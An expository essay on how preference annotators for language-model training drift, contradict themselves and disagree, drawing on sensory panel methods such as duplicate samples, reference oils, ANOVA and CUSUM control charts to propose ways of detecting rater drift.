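# Rater drift and calibration in preference annotation, viewed through food sensory panel science

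## What do tasting panels and preference annotators do, and how can a rater go wrong?

Preference annotators compare answers from a language model and record which one is better. AI developers pay them to do this because they train their models on the results. Annotators disagree with one another and reverse their own earlier choices, and their standards may shift over the weeks of a project. Food tasting panels have the same problems. For decades, sensory scientists, who measure food by having people taste it, have handled these problems by treating the taster as a measuring instrument that needs checking because it can read too high, read erratically or slowly go out of adjustment.

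### From a choice to a score

A preference label records that a rater judged one answer better than another. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Last, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

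*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early and influential case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so one person's judgement on one occasion produces many labels. The researchers found that labels from a single ranking were strongly correlated. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

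Newer projects often show annotators two answers and ask how much better one is. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their rating in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Lambert describes scales with five and eight steps, and notes that developers have often reduced the rating to a plain choice between the two answers before training the reward model on it. This discards the strength of the preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, choices that don't show which preference is stronger.

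The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 of 100 judgements will go to A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. For each label, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The program then changes the reward model to reduce the penalty, which after a vote for B means lowering A's score relative to B's.

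The formula has no term for the rater. It counts a label from a careful person on Monday the same as one from a tired person on Friday, and it treats the 27 judgements that go to B as random variation around a fixed gap. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain that for this to work, a developer has to assume that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the truth when raters disagree. They grant that these assumptions are plausible where one answer is clearly better, but the other pairs cause problems.

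### Panels of tasters

A descriptive panel is a small group of trained tasters who score the intensity of defined attributes, such as how sweet a lemonade is or how crisp a biscuit is. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (2021), a review of the field, cites guidance that a panel leader who needs ten tasters at each session should recruit about 40 candidates and select 20. A consumer panel is a larger group of untrained people who say what they like or prefer. A discrimination test checks only whether people can tell two products apart. The best-known version is the triangle test, in which a taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and must pick the odd one out. Someone who guesses will be right a third of the time. Because the test has a correct answer, panel leaders also use it to select and train tasters.

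The descriptive panel is the kind that serves as an instrument. The current edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guidelines for checking such panels, *Sensory analysis* (2021), opens by describing the panel as an instrument for identifying a product's sensory attributes and assessing their magnitude. Like a thermometer, which can't show whether a bath is pleasant, trained tasters can't show whether a product is. Product development managers often ask which recipe is best, but *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* states plainly that a company needs consumers, not trained assessors, to answer that question. The field also falls short of its own standards. An earlier survey cited in that review found that only 20% of the papers examined had used even one tool to measure the panel's performance.

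Developers ask preference annotators a consumer's question, which answer is better, but treat them much like a descriptive panel, with screening tests, written guidelines and an introduction to the project, so annotators fit neither kind of panel. Wang and colleagues required their annotators for programming questions to have work experience in software and to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow such instructions or their own values. The answer strongly affects whether anyone can calibrate a preference at all.

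### Eight tasters and their faults

In a hypothetical panel, eight tasters score the sweetness of three lemonades from 0 to 10. One lemonade has a little sugar, one a moderate amount and one a lot. Everyone tastes all three early and late in a session on Monday, and again early and late in a session on Friday. Each cell lists the three scores from least to most sugar.

| Taster | Monday, early | Monday, late | Friday, early | Friday, late | Fault |
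|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3 5 7 | 3 5 7 | 3 5 7 | 3 5 7 | none |
| Jan | 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 | no discrimination |
| Pia | 7 5 3 | 7 5 3 | 7 5 3 | 7 5 3 | no agreement |
| Tom | 1 3 5 | 1 3 5 | 1 3 5 | 1 3 5 | severity |
| Ruth | 4 5 6 | 4 5 6 | 4 5 6 | 4 5 6 | scale compression |
| Karl | 5 4 8 | 2 6 6 | 4 5 7 | 1 5 7 | random noise |
| Mei | 3 5 7 | 3 5 7 | 4 6 8 | 4 6 8 | drift |
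| Omar | 3 5 7 | 5 5 6 | 3 5 7 | 5 4 5 | fatigue |

Ines, the reference rater, has perfect repeatability, meaning that she reproduces her own judgement of the same item. She also has discrimination, meaning that she reliably gives different scores to different items. Jan is as repeatable as Ines, but his scores are useless because he lacks discrimination, so a panel leader needs to check both. Pia repeats herself and separates the lemonades, but scores them in reverse order. She lacks agreement, a match between her judgements and those of the others.

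ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2012), since superseded, defines agreement between assessors as giving similar scores to the same product. The current edition defines it as showing the same differences between products. Tom, who scores everything two points below Ines, fails the old definition but passes the new one. His fault is severity, the tendency to score everything lower or higher than others do. ISO calls this assessor bias and measures it against the true score or, if that is unknown, the panel's average. Such a taster may use the scale differently or have a different sensitivity to sugar. The 2012 edition adds that a taster who deviates may even have superior ability, which makes their results particularly useful. A low agreement score is therefore a reason to investigate a rater, but isn't a good enough reason on its own to dismiss them.

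Ruth's fault is scale compression, which means she uses a narrower part of the scale for the same differences. On a graph of her scores against Ines's, the points lie on a line with a slope of one half. A slope of 1 would mean their scores had the same spread. Tom's line has a slope of 1 but sits two points too low.

Both faults also occur among annotators who rate AI output or similar material. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Their individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. These faults are harder to identify in preference labels. Wang and colleagues noticed that annotators from one supplier often called an answer "better" or "much better", while annotators from another, who handled the questions in languages other than English,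 more often chose "slightly better". One supplier may have trained its staff to be bolder, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. The data don't show which explanation is right.

Karl's scores vary, but his four scores for each lemonade average exactly 3, 5 and 7. His error is random noise, so collecting more of his scores will correct it, but this won't work for Tom or Ruth. When raters choose between two answers, repeatability is the share of pairs on which a rater picks the same answer again. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their first choices hidden, they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. We can't tell from that figure alone whether they were noisy like Karl or had changed like Mei.

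Rater drift is a systematic change over time in how a rater judges the same items. Mei's scores, for example, have risen by a point by Friday and stay there. Omar instead gets tired during each session until he can barely tell the lemonades apart, but after a rest he does as well as Ines. ISO warns panel leaders to limit the number of samples in a session because of this kind of fatigue.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying, and one of them may have drifted. They labelled two batches on different days. The first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. The second annotator labelled 5.6% of the items from 2026 "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change seems to have happened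 between sittings rather than gradually. The items came in random order, which makes an accidental difference between the batches less likely. But drift means judging the *same* items differently, and there is little evidence of that. Of 80 items that this annotator unknowingly saw twice, only two changed to "annoying" and none changed back, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

### When everyone drifts together

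Mei's change is easy to catch in principle. She matched Ines on Monday and scored a point above her on Friday, so her agreement with the rest of the panel has changed. But if all eight tasters add a point on Friday, Tom is still two points below Ines, the lemonades are as far apart as before, and every statistic that compares tasters with each other stays the same. The change is visible only because the same lemonade now gets higher scores. ISO defines panel drift this way, as a change in where on the scale the panel places a constant reference product.

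The same can happen with choices. Suppose seven in ten raters prefer the shorter of two answers in week one, and seven in ten prefer the longer by week six. Two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time in both weeks (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so a project manager who monitors agreement won't see that the majority has reversed. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from both weeks, the votes split evenly and the reward model learns that the answers are equally good, which the majority didn't believe in either week.

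Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that if each rater's state of mind pushes choices in a random direction around a stable preference, the effect is extra noise that fades as labels accumulate. But if working conditions push most raters the same way for a long period, collecting more labels does not average out the effect, and checks based on agreement do not remove it. The logic is sound, but how often this happens is unclear. Theirs is a hypothesis paper and, as they acknowledge, most public evidence of strain on annotators comes from people who screen harmful content, not from people who compare answers.

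The way developers buy preference labels makes shared drift plausible and hard to see. Lambert describes a supplier delivering labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with part of the first weeks spent on further calibration. Lambert adds that developers want the answers to come from recent versions of their own model, so the answers being rated change too. If raters favour longer answers in week six, their taste may have shifted, or the newer model may write better long answers. Lambert asks whether repeatedly labelling the same kind of thing shifts a person's preferences, and leaves the question open.

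### Full tables and sparse ones

The imaginary lemonade data had a feature that real preference data mostly lack: every taster scored every product, several times. That is normal for a descriptive panel. For a check on performance, ISO suggests for example two or three replicates of three or four samples, with the order varied so that no sample always follows the same one. Ten tasters, four lemonades and three replicates make 120 scores for sweetness alone. With that table an analyst can estimate each taster's repeatability, severity and use of the scale separately. (When there are many products, panels sometimes taste a balanced selection instead.)

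Preference datasets, by contrast, often have only one label per comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, because of cost, a single contractor labelled most of the comparisons for InstructGPT. Kaufmann and colleagues had a dataset with four labels per pair and kept only one, to imitate typical practice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open datasets each annotator rates a separate set of answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, wanted to compare groups of annotators but could not use two well-known datasets. In PRISM, one participant handles each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and the publishers of HelpSteer2 released combined scores without the annotators' identities. Jha did find MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each. Data in which the *same*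 person judges the same pair twice are even rarer, and Ghafouri and colleagues count the lack of such repeats among the gaps in widely used datasets.

Repeat labels are sparse for a decent reason. A panel leader wants to know about four lemonades, while a reward model has to score answers to whatever users may ask, and the InstructGPT team alone used 33,000 prompts to train theirs. Only labels on new pairs widen that coverage. But when a lone rater picks the answer that others would have rejected, the record looks the same whether the cause was noise, fatigue, drift or an honest difference in taste.

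Collecting several labels per pair helps only if the developer keeps them. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed best on each pair, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two steps apart. They report an agreement of 0.89, on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and credit the filtering for part of it. But this filtering is most likely to discard the labels that would have shown which annotators were severe, erratic or drifting.

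## How often do preference annotators contradict themselves and each other?

Showing annotators the same item twice would test whether they contradict themselves, but few preference datasets contain such repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues used text-similarity software to search two datasets for cases where one person had happened to give scores for two similar prompts. In PRISM, participants chatted with language models and scored the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators used a scale of the same size to score how harmful prompts were. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

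Some individual inconsistencies are hard to justify. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a close paraphrase of it.

### What the inconsistent scores might mean

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four explanations for why a person's answer changes, each with its own remedy. They applied these explanations to 44 PRISM cases in which a person had scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart.

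| Explanation | Meaning | Cases | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | the person has no opinion but answers anyway | 25 | exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | ask the question better |
| Measurement artifact | the person misread the task or the reply | 4 | fix the task or screen the annotators |
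| Genuine preference | the person has a real view that hasn't settled | 1 | use it for training |

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated poorly from one survey to the next. The researchers' example of a constructed preference is a participant who scored the same neutral reply 87 one time and 54 another. The reply was about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and it could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the participant had in mind that day. The researchers also note that repeated ratings can't detect when annotators interpret a question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

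The distinctions are useful, but we can learn little about annotators in general from the counts in the table. The researchers looked only at cases that were already inconsistent, so, as they acknowledge, they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. They don't report how many identical replies people scored twice without a large change, so we don't know how often large changes occurred among exact repeats. The sorting also depended heavily on the topic. The researchers were likely to call a case a non-attitude if they could think of no reason to prefer one greeting to another, and they put all 18 cases of small talk in that category. But PRISM participants scored several models' replies to their opening message side by side, so in some of these cases the same greeting may have earned 100 beside a clumsy reply and 10 beside a charming one.

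### Problems with the headline figures

The 19.9% for PRISM is less reliable than it looks, because the search matched prompts but not replies. When the researchers also required identical replies, 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs dropped out. In those pairs a person had given different scores to different replies, as annotators are supposed to do. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity cut-off but has 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The researchers don't explain the difference. The rate in this check stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which would make sense if most of these pairs were different replies to one prompt.

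The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In three, the two prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, the researchers expected one prompt to score higher, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail. For those four pairs, a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction is a sign of careful reading. Going by the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations are gaps of this kind.

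The three pairs with equivalent prompts are a better test. In those pairs, 29% of observations differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Even these figures may overstate the inconsistency, because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the annotators may have disagreed with that decision. They gave the first reactor prompt an average score of 79.6 and the second 64.7, so as a group they found the first one worse.

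Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the mean rating by 13.2 points. For this analysis they used a different measure of inconsistency, one that doesn't require repeats. They took each annotator's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided the variance of those scores by the variance in small random samples of the same annotator's scores. They counted a low ratio as consistent.

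The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To get the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. They report that 17 prompts flipped when all five came from the consistent half and 11 when all five came from the other half, but they don't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. With five voters, some close verdicts will flip by chance. Whether such filtering improves a reward model is an open question, as the researchers say.

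They also found that the consistent annotators were harsher (inconsistency and mean harm rating correlated at −.65), and concluded that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The upper limit of the scale could produce some of this correlation by itself. Suppose a lenient annotator scores five prompts on one theme 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. A harsh annotator sees the same differences but starts 40 points higher, and because the scale stops at 100, gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Both score five harmless prompts 0, 0, 10, 10 and 20. The inconsistency ratio is then 0.28 for the lenient annotator and 0.04 for the harsh one, though neither has contradicted themselves. Dividing by the annotator's own spread doesn't solve this, because the harmless prompts keep the harsh annotator's overall spread wide. It is unclear how much of the real correlation arises this way, but a developer who filtered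 on this ratio might select harsh annotators as well as careful ones.

These are all scores for single items, not choices between items. Someone who scores everything 20 points higher on Friday than on Monday fails the 15-point test on every item but still makes the same choices. There is some evidence that choices are steadier. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, rankings from annotators who compared pairs correlated with the consensus at .78 to .92, compared with .71 to .87 for annotators who scored items one at a time. These correlations measure agreement with others, not whether people would repeat their own choices.

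### Choosing again after a break

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is much closer to ordinary preference labelling. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about them and one without. The 68.0% self-agreement mentioned earlier comes from 75 repeated comparisons by ten people, who were more consistent when their first preference was stronger. They chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

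That pattern is expected, but the sample is small. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the overall figure could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. The choices were also probably easier than usual, because the researchers screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the largest relevant differences. But moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a failure here, so not all of the remaining 32% are reversals. Someone picking at random from the five options would land on the same side 40% of the time. In response to these results, the researchers built and tested their model on only the 291 clear preferences out of 673 that weren't ties.

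Annotators who judge the same pairs twice could match their own earlier choices 68% of the time for different reasons. Suppose, ignoring ties, that they have a favourite in every pair and pick it 80% of the time. Their two choices match if they pick the favourite twice (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or miss it twice (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which adds up to 0.68. About one label in five would then go against the annotator's usual preference. But the match rate would also be 68% if they were certain about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. In that case, a developer would have no preference to recover in most of the pairs.

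This noise also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If the "much better" labels are as repeatable as the retest suggests, then under the first set of assumptions people picked their favourite about 85% of the time. A model that always predicted each participant's favourite would therefore match only about 85% of those labels. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched 72.8%, about 12 percentage points below that estimated limit.

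In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Robert Hodgson tested the consistency of between 65 and 70 expert wine judges a year from 2005 to 2008. The judges tasted 30 wines in a sitting, including triplicate samples from the same bottle. About one judge in ten kept all three scores within a single medal range, while another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Because the three samples came in the same sitting, a slow change in standards can't explain the inconsistency. Still, keeping three scores within one medal range is a stricter test than choosing the same side twice. The judges also scored each wine on its own, so their task was more like PRISM's than like a comparison of two answers.

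Two other retests come from annotation work that doesn't involve preferences, and their results differ. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first, though different people agreed only moderately (.33 to .61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The raters seem to have been consistent with themselves but different from one another. However, one point is a generous margin, since two random ratings on a five-point scale fall that close together 52% of the time.

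For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their second-round scores correlated with each other at .678, up from weak correlations in the first round. This was higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second scores. Perhaps both had arrived at a similar and clearer idea of the task. Part of the increase may also be statistical, since the researchers seem to have chosen texts by how much the annotators first disagreed, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second try.

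In any retest, people who remember their first answer may repeat it to appear consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoided this by giving the two presentation orders of each pair to different people, but a mismatch may then reflect disagreement between two people rather than inconsistency in either one. The paper also estimates that running its full set of checks with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

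Simple repeats are far cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of five annotators who each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget and gives 100 repeats per annotator. That would measure each annotator's repeatability to within about nine percentage points if it were 70%, which is more precise than the three-day retest's estimate for all ten participants together. With their suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, the margin would be 20 points or more.

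### Agreement with other annotators

There is far more evidence on how often annotators agree with each other than on how often they agree with themselves, because measuring it only requires two people to compare the same pair of answers. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, which is typical of the early figures. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites several papers from 2023 for its claim that many preference datasets contain more than 20% noise. For *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues asked three PhD students to compare 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. Any two students agreed on 76.7% to 80.0% of the pairs, which the researchers compared with a range of 60% to 75%.

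Some published noise rates are much more extreme. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists estimates of 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39.0% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. These are estimates of how many labels are wrong, not of how often annotators contradict themselves or each other. I hesitate to take the SHP figure literally, because the dataset would be almost worthless if nearly half of its two-way labels were wrong.

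Measured agreement between annotators can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two human annotators gave exactly the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, but they avoided contradicting each other 90.0% of the time because one often called a tie where the other had a preference. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found that some annotators never called a tie, while others did so in up to a quarter of comparisons. Those who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

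Agreement also rises when the question has a right answer. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels in a comparison task the researchers call objectively decidable, and all three agreed on 70 of 100 items. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated AI answers, and their ratings correlated at .967 on average. Correlations that high usually require answers that range from clearly bad to clearly good, which even a careless rater can put in the right order.

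Agreement rates are hard to interpret unless annotators also judge some pairs more than once, because inconsistency and differences in taste can produce the same rate. Two people with identical tastes who each pick their favourite 85% of the time will agree on about 75% of pairs. Two people who always pick their favourite, but have different favourites in a quarter of the pairs, will also agree on 75%. The developer should collect more labels in the first case, but in the second, more labels will only measure the split more precisely.

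### How can tasters disagree and the panel still be reliable?

Food companies routinely work with consumers who agree far less than this. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods by untrained consumers, who rated how similar each product was to the animal version. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was .077, which means they disagreed only about 8% less than they would by chance. When one consumer rated one product above another, a second consumer put the two in the same order 54.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

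The median consumer put two products in the same order as the average of the other panelists 65.0% of the time. Panels of three did so 68.5% of the time, and panels of five 72.5%. But when the researchers split the whole panel into random halves, the reliability between the two halves' rankings was .825.

Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose each score is the sum of the product's true average and a personal deviation, and the deviations have 12 times the variance of the differences between products. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from the products. For one person that is 1 / (1 + 12), or about .077. If we average k people, the products differ as much as before, but the variance of the deviations shrinks to a kth of its size:

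reliability of the panel's mean = 1 / (1 + 12/k)

With five people this gives .29, with 50 it gives .81, and with 100 it gives .89. Thomas and colleagues had at least 100 ratings per product, so half a panel was at least 50 people, and .81 is close to the .825 they found. The match may be partly luck, because their alpha and split-half figure treat the ratings somewhat differently. Even so, a signal too weak to see in any one person's ratings can be quite clear in the average of a hundred people's.

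The same happens with annotators. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare different placements of advertising in AI answers. The researchers split these comparisons into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was .975 where the adverts carried a label and .966 where they didn't. The researchers point out that this shows only that the overall result is reproducible, and doesn't set a limit on how well a person or model could do.

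A reliable average can still be wrong. The calculation assumes that personal deviations are independent, which fails when raters drift together. The deviations also include lasting differences in taste, not just noise. If half the panel loves smoky bacon and half hates it, a large panel will produce a stable middling score that matches neither group's opinion.

Preference datasets with one label per pair have no panel to average, but training a reward model on thousands of pairs has a similar effect. If many annotators have compared concise answers with rambling ones, their random errors will largely cancel out, even though no two people saw the same pair. This works best for differences that come up often. On an unusual medical question or a rare programming language, the model may have learned from only a handful of people's judgements, and a panel of five consumers in *TASTEBENCH* was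 wrong more than a quarter of the time.

These figures are too different to show that annotators are more reliable than tasters. The closest match is between the 54.7% for two consumers and the 72.6% for two InstructGPT contractors, since both compare one person with another. But the consumers were untrained and scored products one at a time, while OpenAI had screened the contractors, who ranked answers side by side. Two brands of plant-based burger may also be much harder to tell apart than a good answer and a bad one. The 68.0% from the three-day retest isn't comparable with either figure, because it compares people with themselves and has a different chance level. A fair comparison would require giving tasters and annotators repeated pairs that are equally hard to tell apart, under the same rule for ties.

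## How is a drifting rater detected?

A single retest can show that annotators change their minds, but not whether their standards are moving in a particular direction. Detecting that requires giving them the same items repeatedly and recording which way their judgements move. Olive oil panels do this routinely because their scores help decide which oils count as extra virgin.

### Duplicates and reference samples

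The International Olive Council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (2026) describe two kinds of hidden check. The first is a duplicate: a panel tastes at most 12 oils a day, and the Council recommends including one oil twice every tasting day. After six to ten duplicates, the panel leader squares the difference between each taster's two scores and averages the squares. If this "precision number" is above 2.0, the taster needs more training. In the Council's example, a taster gives one oil 2.6 and then 2.9, another 0.9 and then 1.6, and has a precision number of 0.22 over six oils, well below the limit. The panel leader calculates a "deviation number" in the same way from the gap between the taster's scores and the panel's median.

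Squaring the differences removes their direction, which is the part that matters for drift. Mei, the taster whose lemonade scores rose by a point between Monday and Friday, would get a precision number of 0 from duplicates within one day. Comparing her Monday and Friday scores would give exactly 1, only half the limit. Duplicates can provide evidence of drift if the leader brings back an oil from weeks ago, keeps the plus and minus signs, and finds that nearly all the differences point upwards. The Council is therefore too pessimistic when it says that duplicates reveal only random error.

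The other check is a reference oil with a known score, which the panel tastes at least once a month. The known score comes from a certified supplier, from earlier tests by many laboratories or from at least three accredited panels. The leader subtracts it from the taster's score and divides the difference by 0.7, the method's usual standard deviation. A result beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 requires action. Mei's extra point gives a result of only 1.4, which is below the warning level. However, the Council also treats seven results in a row on the same side of zero as a sign of trouble, and she would meet this criterion after seven months with one reference a month.

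Because the known score comes from outside the panel, it can also reveal when a whole panel has drifted together. The International Olive Council's *Guidelines for the Accomplishment of Requirements of Standard ISO 17025* (2021) add a test, held at least once a year, in which panels from different laboratories taste the same oils, partly to find such systematic errors.

Both checks carry over to annotation. A duplicate is a pair of answers that the rater judged some weeks earlier, preferably shown again in the opposite order. A reference is an anchor pair with an agreed judgement. Text has the advantage that it doesn't change in storage, as oil does. But annotators may recognise a memorable answer, and the agreed judgement can go out of date if the facts or the developer's guidelines change.

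### What the ISO standard asks for

ISO's 2021 guidelines for descriptive panels, which are current but under review, describe a dedicated test in which tasters score samples like those they normally assess. The panel leader should expect at least two of the samples to differ clearly on each important attribute, and everyone should taste each sample the same number of times. The leader then measures the tasters' discrimination, agreement and repeatability, and repeats the test periodically if they need to renew a certificate.

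Panel leaders can also check for drift using scores from routine work. In that case, ISO recommends judging tasters only on attributes where the panel as a whole found differences, since people naturally disagree about products that are nearly the same. The same caution applies to annotators who disagree about two equally good answers.

The main statistical tool is analysis of variance, which compares how much a taster's scores differ between products with how much they differ between repeats of the same product. Omar, the taster who gets tired, scored the three lemonades 3, 5 and 7 early on Monday and 5, 5 and 6 late that day. The variation is 3.17 between lemonades and 0.83 between repeats, a ratio of 3.8. Someone scoring at random would reach that ratio about 15% of the time, so Omar fails the usual 5% standard.

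In the European Sensory Network's *Efficient application of panel monitoring can improve the value* (2008), the sensory scientist Ciarán Forde recommends checking performance every time a panel produces data. One of Forde's methods is to plot each taster's result on this test against the size of their error. Jan, who scores everything 5, would have no error and no discrimination, while Karl would stand out for his large error.

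Mei would pass on both days, because she separates the lemonades perfectly each time. To detect her drift, the analysis has to include the session. The withdrawn 2012 ISO edition had a version with products, tasters and sessions as separate factors. If Mei's average rises by a point while Ines's stays the same, this analysis shows an interaction between taster and session. If everyone's average rises by a point, it shows a difference between sessions, as long as the panel tasted the same products both times.

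The current ISO edition still defines panel drift and keeps brief clauses on following performance over time, but it excludes comparisons between evaluations "separated in time" from its scope and no longer includes the annexes on control charts. A panel leader worried about drift will therefore find more practical help in the olive oil guidelines.

Comparing tasters with the panel's average, as ISO recommends, can also understate drift. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* points out that this average includes the taster's own scores, and recommends leaving them out. In a panel of eight, Mei's extra point raises the average by an eighth of a point, so she seems to have moved by 0.88. If only three people rate each item, as is common in annotation, she would seem to have moved by 0.67.

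### Control charts

A control chart plots successive results against limits that a stable process should rarely cross. In a Shewhart chart, each result counts separately, and the alarm usually goes off when a result is more than three standard deviations from the expected value. This works well for sudden, large errors. Mei's drift is only 1.4 standard deviations, so each reference oil has about a 6% chance of triggering the alarm, and detecting the drift would take 17 references on average.

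A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small deviations. After each reference, the leader measures the taster's deviation in standard deviations, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. A stable taster's total stays near zero. Mei's total grows by about 0.9 each time, so an alarm set at 5 would go off after about six references. For a stable taster, both charts raise a false alarm only once in several hundred references. CUSUM suits slow changes, such as the decline in morale Forde describes when tasting becomes routine.

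Anchor pairs have right and wrong answers instead of scores, but a manager can chart them too. Suppose a rater has been matching the agreed judgement on 80% of anchors, and the manager wants to detect a drop to 70%. A simple CUSUM adds 3 points for each wrong answer, subtracts 1 for each right one, and again never goes below zero. At 80% correct, the total tends to fall by 0.2 per anchor (0.2 × 3 − 0.8). At 70%, it tends to rise by 0.2 (0.3 × 3 − 0.7).

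### How many anchors does it take?

The simplest way to test for this fall is to collect a fixed number of anchor judgements and count the right answers. The manager might accept a 5% chance of accusing a rater who hasn't changed and want an 80% chance of catching one who has. The number of anchors is then

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. The square roots measure how much single judgements vary before and after the fall. The manager would raise the alarm if the rater got 80 or fewer of the 109 right.

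The next table assumes that a rater makes 100 judgements a day and that five of them are anchors.

| Fall in accuracy | Anchors needed | Working days | Ordinary labels in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 6 | about 550 |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 22 | about 2,070 |
| 80% to 75% | 419 | 84 | about 7,960 |

At 50 cents a judgement, 109 anchors cost about $55 per rater, or $2,200 for a team of 40. The delay is the bigger problem, because Lambert's example project lasts about six weeks and more than four of them would pass before the manager could detect the drift. If the anchors are as hard as the other pairs, the rater would have added about 200 extra wrong labels by then. Using anchors at the Olive Council's minimum rate of 9% would cut the wait to 12 or 13 days.

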